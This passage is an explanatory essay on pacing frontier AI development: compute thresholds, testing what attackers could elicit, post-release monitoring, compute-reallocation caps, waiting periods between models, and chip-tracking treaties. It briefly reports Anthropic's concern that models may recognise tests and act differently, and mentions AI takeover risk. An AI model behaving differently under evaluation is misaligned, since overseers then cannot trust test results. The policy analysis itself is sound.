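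American state laws require less. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting compute used in later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the law sets no safety margin or testing interval. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute figure. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also used it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the European Code.

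Anthropic's chief executive wants federal law to go further. His outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes testing, audits and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A speed limit would cap g, so a regulator could calculate a margin that stays wide enough.

### Why a fixed compute threshold misses more each year

Compute thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can estimate its training compute before it has a model to test. But as algorithms improve, a developer can get the same ability with less compute. If efficiency rises by a factor of s each year, an ability that needed C FLOP when a law passed needs C / s^t FLOP after t years.

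| Years after the law passes | Compute needed if efficiency rises threefold a year | If it rises tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

If training a model with a certain ability takes just enough compute to bring it under California's law, the compute needed would fall to the European threshold within about two years at the slower rate, and within one at the faster rate. After that, a developer could build a model with that ability without crossing either threshold.

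Better inference methods further reduce the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model that performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini on a high setting once researchers applied a new inference method. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters, and its developers reported training the Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens. Using the approximation 6 × parameters × tokens, its training compute was a little under 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the European threshold.

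Changes to a finished model can also fall below a regulatory compute threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies somebody else's model as responsible for a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Of the additions that Davidson and colleagues examined, training on cleaned scientific papers used the most extra compute, about 10% of the original run.

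A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year as chips get cheaper and budgets grow, including some whose models are far behind the best. Grok 4's training run, the largest publicly known by mid-2026, used about five times as much compute as California's threshold and fifty times as much as Europe's. Legislators therefore have good reasons to raise a threshold, to spare developers of ordinary models, and to lower it, to catch dangerous models that need less compute. The European Commission can change Europe's threshold, and a Californian state department must review the state's definition every year from 2027, but no new number can achieve both aims.

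One alternative is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes covering general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This line moves automatically as algorithms improve. But a model that could help build a biological weapon would eventually drop out of the definition as rivals overtook it, even though it could still help just as much. *Frontier AI Auditing* also acknowledges that a system trained on special data could be dangerous in one field despite poor general scores. A compute threshold works best as an easy way to decide whom to question, with tests of specific abilities used to decide what safeguards a model needs.

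### Testing for what a given attacker could do

Those tests need a stopping point, because testers can always try more tokens or another tool. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers ask "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" instead of looking for the absolute limit of a model's ability.

For the laboratory worried about break-ins, the actor might be a criminal group with $100,000, four skilled programmers and three months. The laboratory's testers would get the same budget and build the best tools they could. If the model still failed, the laboratory could say fairly precisely what it had ruled out. But a test with 2.5 million tokens may show only that the model fails on a budget to which no serious attacker would keep.

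The budget should state the date it applies to as well as the amount. At the recent rate of improvement in chips, money that buys 50 million tokens now could buy about 75 million in a year. Testers who expect the model to stay available until then should use the larger budget. They should also allow for better tools, which are harder to predict.

This is the most practical of the paper's suggestions, because developers can adopt it without new technology. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose which attackers to plan for, and a developer that plans only for criminals will underestimate what a government could do. Goemans and colleagues suggest building tests with rival developers, outside testers and national security agencies, but accept that even a good standard may not anticipate everything users will discover.

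### Watching models after release

The paper proposes continuous reassessment to deal with these discoveries. Developers would follow agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites, research papers and social media. When somebody published a better way to use a model, the developer would repeat its dangerous-capability tests with the new method. This would shorten the gap between tests for gains that occur without a new training run.

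Attackers don't publish their best tools, though. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex hacking system around Claude Code, and Anthropic found it by investigating use of its own service. A developer that runs its own model can look for such activity and add safeguards. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. Developers of downloadable models have less chance to correct a mistake, so they need a wider margin before release.

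Cloud companies might be able to help, since large inference gains require a lot of compute. They could check who their customers are, scan some activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of chip use. The paper describes these methods as most promising in combination. If a filter flagged dangerous content while a customer's compute use suddenly rose, the company might have grounds to inspect specific records. But honest customers also run huge jobs, privacy law limits what a cloud company can read, and nobody has studied in depth whether this would be feasible. For now, monitoring by the developer is a much firmer basis for a safety plan.

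### How much weight forecasts can carry

If testers can't find everything, they need to estimate how much they have missed. Goemans and colleagues want researchers to measure and predict the gap between a plain model and the same model with extra inference and better tools. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework assigned similar work to the company's Preparedness team, which was to forecast risks as well as test for them.

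Inference gains look easiest to forecast, because performance often follows a regular curve as token use grows, and a laboratory can extend that curve beyond the largest budget it tested. Gains from tools and surrounding programs are harder to forecast because they depend on new ideas, though researchers can measure how much past ideas contributed. It is difficult to establish even the current size of gains from special data and equipment.

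The paper concludes that it is currently hard to make forecasting "load-bearing for frontier safety", which means a laboratory shouldn't yet base an important safety decision on a forecast alone. Evidence from Anthropic supports this. The company couldn't confidently estimate its own sixfold margin in 2024. It then took some comfort from smooth progress, but its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that a model's relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and a forecast based on such tests could be too low.

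A weak forecast is still useful for deciding to prepare early. A laboratory that wrongly forecasts a dangerous model within a year builds some safeguards too soon, but if it wrongly relies on a forecast that danger is three years away, it may release a dangerous model without those safeguards. Anthropic used a forecast in the safer direction in November, when it declared the threshold met before it thought any released model had met it. A company that wants to use a forecast to postpone safeguards should have to show much stronger evidence, including a record of accurate past predictions.

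### The cost of a wide margin

Wide margins can delay the release of harmless models. At twelvefold annual growth, a 26-fold margin covers almost 16 months of progress. If reaching the alert automatically blocked release, customers could go more than a year without models that posed no serious danger. They would include security staff who could have used the models to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises a similar concern about rules in general, and calls for adjustable thresholds that balance safety against useful innovation.

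The best reply is to let the alert start preparation without blocking release. Google's framework works roughly this way, with an alert leading to a closer assessment and a plan. A false alarm then takes up staff time and perhaps leads to some unnecessary safeguards, but customers still get the model. Restrictions can also vary by user. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes using capability thresholds to decide which users can access which capabilities, so a hospital's security team could get a hacking tool that the developer withholds from anonymous customers.

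This doesn't remove the conflict when testers can't tell whether a model is already dangerous. If users' tools might add more capability than the tests allowed for, a cautious laboratory will sometimes hold back a model that would have done no harm. Reducing L makes this happen less often. If safeguards are designed in advance and can be switched on within three months, the margin in the first example falls from 26 to about 7, a bigger reduction than testing twice as often would give.

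A company can also move an alert that has gone off too early, as Google's framework permits. It may do this because test results justify the change or because it is impatient to release a profitable model, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. Before the company moves the alert, an outside evaluator with access to the results could check whether the model is far from the threshold.

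## How to slow development without building up an overhang

A laboratory that can't finish its safeguards in time can slow development, either alone or under a rule that also binds its rivals. But a limit on training leaves the hardware in place, so anyone who designs the limit has to decide how the chips will be used in the meantime and how the limit will end.

Detailed proposals appeared in the second half of 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. A week later, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) set out four options for pacing development within the United States, and other writers followed in the autumn. Most of the proposals use one or more of the limits below.

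| What the rule limits | What builds up meanwhile | What a developer can do when the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| The size of training runs | Chips, and methods that researchers can test on small models | Put the whole reserve into one run |
| The share of compute used for capability research | Chips, which are busy serving customers or doing safety research | Move those chips back to capability research |
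| The supply of chips | Better algorithms for the existing chips | Order more chips and wait for delivery |
| How soon a new model can help build the next | A few weeks' growth in chips, and one finished model | Use that model for research, then wait again after the next |

Critics of a pause usually have in mind a limit on training runs, which does leave the largest reserve of computing power available for a single run.

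### Counting compute and moving it

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, by Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project (2026), proposes keeping the chips running but changing what they are used for. The plan starts with a way to find out how each company uses its compute.

First, the company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records the chip-hours used and details such as the chip type, the user, the model, and whether the results feed into training.

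Next, the company converts the chip-hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Capability research covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. It includes experimenting with algorithms, preparing training data, training better models, and running existing models to help with any of these. The company also estimates its idle compute, such as spare machines and new racks that aren't in use yet. This estimate helps spot an overhang, since a company waiting for a cap to end might leave chips switched off.

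Finally, the company regularly publishes the share of its compute that goes to each use, and an independent auditor checks the figures. Competitors could then believe the company if it claimed to be slowing down.

With these disclosures in place, companies would move compute away from capability research. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on classifiers that watch for misuse, 4% on other research and 7% idle. When the company cuts all capability work to about a fifth of its compute, the share serving customers rises to 51%, and misuse classifiers and other research rise to 11% each.

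They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway burst of progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail.

A simple calculation gives a similar delay. If a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 15%, the compute for that research falls by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's recently did, its research compute will stay about 13 months behind where it would have been. If the total only doubles each year, research compute will be 25 months behind. The delay in capability could be shorter because researchers keep what they already know, or longer because AI models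 that could help them would also arrive later.

The cap's effectiveness depends on sorting jobs correctly. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers limits on inputs such as compute fairly easy to game. A company could describe capability experiments as safety research, or serve customers and then train on the models' answers. Larsen and Dean account for the second tactic by separately counting customer work that feeds back into training.

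Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company gains little from disguising capability research as safety work if its rivals can read it. This version is also stricter. At least 70% of compute must serve outside customers and 25% must go to the published safety work, which leaves at most 5% for everything else.

Auditors already have some tools for detecting AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified it with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on companies that try to disguise their work. Distinguishing capability research from safety research is harder than detecting training, because both can involve training a model. To tell them apart, an auditor would need access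 to the company's logs and staff as well as data on its power use.

The rule must also set the period over which the share is measured. If a company had to stay below 15% on average over a year, it could give all its compute to capability research for nearly 55 days and none for the rest of the year. That would be long enough for a very large training run. Applying the limit to each week would prevent this.

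### How the cap comes off

Larsen and Dean's figures also show the risk of lifting the cap all at once. If the share of the company's compute used for research returns immediately from 15% to 64%, its research compute rises 4.3-fold. If its total hardware doubled while the cap was in force, it then has 8.5 times as much research compute as the cap allowed on its first day. Under Gan's assumption that research speeds up with the square root of compute, research would go about twice as fast as just before the cap ended, and almost three times as fast as when the cap began.

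The company could instead raise the share in steps. The table assumes that hardware doubles every year and that the cap has already lasted one year. It shows research compute as a multiple of what the cap allowed on its first day. In the gradual version, the company multiplies the share by about 1.44 every six months.

| Time | Share if released at once | Research compute | Share if released in steps | Research compute |
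|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before release | 15% | 2 | 15% | 2 |
| Start of release | 64% | 8.5 | 22% | 2.9 |
| 6 months later | 64% | 12 | 31% | 5.8 |
| 12 months later | 64% | 17 | 45% | 12 |
| 18 months later | 64% | 24 | 64% | 24 |

Both companies have the same research compute after 18 months. But the gradual release gives safety staff three intermediate stages at which to test models and fix faults, and research compute only roughly doubles from one stage to the next.

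This schedule works because the hardware grows fairly slowly. If a company's compute quadrupled each year, a constant 15% share would already double its research compute every six months. Raising the share as well would make research grow faster than the schedule allows. A release plan should therefore limit the amount of research compute and adjust the share to fit.

A limit on the share of compute used for research lets research compute grow with the hardware during the cap, so some of the reserve comes into use before the cap ends. If regulators instead froze research at a fixed number of chips, and hardware doubled, the jump on the day of release would be 8.5-fold instead of 4.3-fold. But a share limit gets looser every year. At fourfold annual growth, the company would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 13 months without breaking any rule.

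Somebody must also decide when each step may begin. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but it may come before the safeguards are ready. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain work and other developers pause related work. They resume only after they have analysed the danger, put precautions in place and reached set safety thresholds. This ties the end of the pause to safety, but meeting the thresholds doesn't make a twentyfold larger training run safe. A better rule would let a developer that passed the tests move up one step in compute, then require it to test again.

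Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure the capabilities of the best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the compute limits in response. If capabilities rose faster than expected after one step, the government could delay the next. Leicht also recommends a sequence, in which governments begin with limits on compute, then add safety standards that developers must meet before going further, and limit how much progress developers may make at a time. This last limit is the most direct protection against an overhang, because it applies however many chips a company has saved up. However, it depends on measuring capabilities, which has proved difficult.

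AI companies shouldn't make these decisions alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A company that controlled the timetable could lift a limit just when its own data centres were ready.

### Fourteen days between models

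Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps and explicitly did not call for an end to training. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could check compliance. Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thought that with current models to study, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

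In the November sequel, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the difference between the proposed period and Anthropic's as a sign of the pressure to balance safety with investors' demands. Amodei said the company might extend its own waiting period.

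Waiting slows progress less than one might expect, because researchers can keep using the previous model. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that a 14-day wait, if kept up throughout the acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the same group's latest model, so the two sets of estimates are not independent, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

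In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days.

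On the other hand, a waiting period creates very little overhang. A company whose compute quadruples each year gains about 5% more compute in 14 days and 26% more in 60. When the wait ends, the company can use the new model on all its research chips, but the model is only one generation ahead of the one it replaces. The reserve of compute doesn't keep growing from one model to the next. However, the wait doesn't reduce any reserve the company already has, so a company with ten times the chips it needed for its last run could still use them all in the next.

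The wording also matters, because Amodei's legal proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to each of these improvements. Under Anthropic's promise, the wait starts after training. A stricter rule would also cover unfinished versions of a model that are already good enough to help with research.

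A longer wait would have more effect. Lifland and colleagues suggested allowing companies to use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. But in Gan's model, if the leading country alone delays using new models for research, it reduces its own risk of catastrophe and raises the world's, because a rival six months behind keeps racing. The delay slows the leader most late in the process, when the rival can catch up at a dangerously high level of capability. Requiring a minimum share of compute to go to customers or safety research spreads the slowdown more evenly. The result depends on assumed numbers, but it's a reason to prefer moving compute to these uses over long waits if there is no international agreement.

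### Six weeks without a training run

Anthropic also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted at least six weeks to secure its models' parameters against theft and to improve alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

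Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and their lead over Chinese rivals seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Lifland's modelling, however, suggests that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the true figure is probably slightly higher. These claims are compatible because a company can lose its place in a close race in six weeks, but research continues during the delay and the later training run can use the results.

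The delay postpones the use of Anthropic's chips without reducing their number. If the company's compute quadruples each year, it will have about 17% more after six weeks, so the January run could be slightly larger than the November one would have been, but not by enough to cause a noticeable jump in capability. The delay mainly helps by giving staff time for security work, which could be valuable if they use it well.

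### Guarding the chips or making fewer

An international ban on advanced AI would have to deal with a much larger stock of hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty for such a ban. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing AI chips, move them into monitored facilities and track new ones as factories made them. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. People could still use the chips to run existing models, so they would keep most of what AI already does for them.

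The agreement would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The two limits work well together. If chips train at a fifth of their rated speed for 8-bit arithmetic, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the banned amount of computation. A hidden group of that size could complete a run that should have been monitored in less than three weeks of training, but a banned run would take too long to be useful.

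By contrast, a country that expelled the inspectors from a monitored facility could break the treaty's main training limit the same morning. At the same speed, a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, like Colossus 2, would pass that limit, 10^24 FLOP, in about half an hour. If nothing went wrong, it could take about ten days to match the largest training run known as of mid-2026, which used about 500 times the limit. Other countries would have very little time to respond, even if they noticed at once.

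The treaty therefore leaves the reserve in place under guard. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research on better algorithms, because such research would make models trained within the limit more capable and increase what the guarded chips could do. They expect the agreement might have to last for decades, and accept that advances in AI methods could weaken it. If computing power per dollar kept growing at its recent rate of 49% a year, the same spending would buy about 54 times as much computing power after ten years. A treaty that lasted for decades would eventually have to limit chip production as well as track it.

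Chips that counted their own operations could make guarding easier, because they could show that they had not been used for a large training run, with less need for inspectors. Ansari reports estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. Existing chips would still need inspectors. Cloud billing records and rough monitoring of power use are available now, but neither would reliably show what a determined government was doing inside a data centre.

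Limits on chip supply are the only design here that reduces the future reserve of compute. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years. When the pause ends, a company whose compute quadrupled each year could train with 16 times as much as before. If a supply limit had held its growth to 1.5 times a year, it would have only 2.25 times as much. Lifting a supply limit would also have a more gradual effect, since a company would have to order chips and a large data centre takes about two years to build.

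But chips are used for more than training the next model. Compute is already scarce, so limiting the supply of chips would raise prices for everyone, including safety researchers and people who defend networks against attack. The limit would also have little effect at first, because companies would keep the chips they already have. Governments could reserve this measure for a pause meant to last several years, when hardware growth would matter most.

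Amodei supports some limits on chips, but they are aimed at China. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists three American bills that Amodei favours (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) and supports them too. Such measures could give American companies more room to slow down, but wouldn't reduce the reserve those companies are building at home.

### Pausing, pacing and the race with China

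Amodei and Lifland agree that AI is moving too fast, but they want very different responses. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful companies can make it safe. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe careful companies could not make it safe. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The MIRI treaty is one of two deals Lifland suggests.

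They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei hopes for a year or two. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If Lifland is right, a small domestic slowdown can't be enough, however well it handles the chips.

A long pause, however, needs a much better plan for hardware. Lifland also suggests the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and resume in 2040. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, each country's compute would grow about a thousandfold in those five years. Gan's example agreement is worthwhile for 19 months, and for only about 25 if each country could verify that the other was doing matching safety research. A five-year pause would therefore require much cheaper monitoring,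 slower growth in chips, or governments that value the agreement more than Gan assumes.

Lifland's fallback is also risky. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. By then it might have a large reserve and a rival close behind, which would put it under pressure to use the reserve quickly. Leicht calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and later resume in a worse position. Leicht still supports pacing, and warns that without it, frightened politicians may choose blunt measures such as ordering companies to use all their compute for customers. Capability researchers would then have no chips until the order ended, when all the chips would become available again at once.

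If the United States slows down, China may not catch up as quickly as Amodei fears, because Chinese developers benefit from American progress. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal if American models were less advanced. In Gan's example, a rival six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's work. The figure comes from fitting a model to assumed catch-up times, so it doesn't measure how much China depends on American research.

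In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a Forethought article, Parrack (2026) bases the case for pacing on hardware. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack considers more important than a research lead of a few months. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. If both used the same share of their compute for research, the American laboratory might work about 1.9 times as fast, so it could give up some speed for safety and still keep pace. Parrack adds that a slower approach might add little delay overall, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back weeks or months.

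The 15% cap would more than cancel this advantage. If the American laboratory had 3.5 times the compute but could use only 15% of it for capability research, while its Chinese counterpart used 64%, the American laboratory would have about 18% less research compute. Raising the cap to about 18% would make them equal. Parrack's argument therefore supports a cap of about 18% or higher, but not the 5% that Lifland and colleagues' minimum shares would leave, unless China slowed down too. The argument also assumes that export controls hold and that China doesn't pool its companies' compute for one project. Parrack considers objections to both assumptions.

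### Who gains from slowing down

Companies might accept a slower pace partly because, as Thompson points out, it suits them commercially. Thompson also thinks the newest AI agents need so much compute that the world needs all the data centres companies are building. If so, a laboratory that moved chips from research to customers could easily sell the extra output. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delayed training run and 14-day wait. Investors evidently weren't alarmed by the slowdown, though the rise doesn't prove they liked it.

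This makes a compute cap easier to adopt than a ban on training. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, moving compute away from capability research raises the share of compute that serves customers from 19% to 51%. But the extra revenue could pay for more data centres, so the cap might enlarge the reserve that companies release when the cap ends. Regulators could watch for this by requiring companies to disclose the chips they have on order as well as those they already use. If orders rose sharply, regulators could lengthen the release schedule before the new chips arrived.
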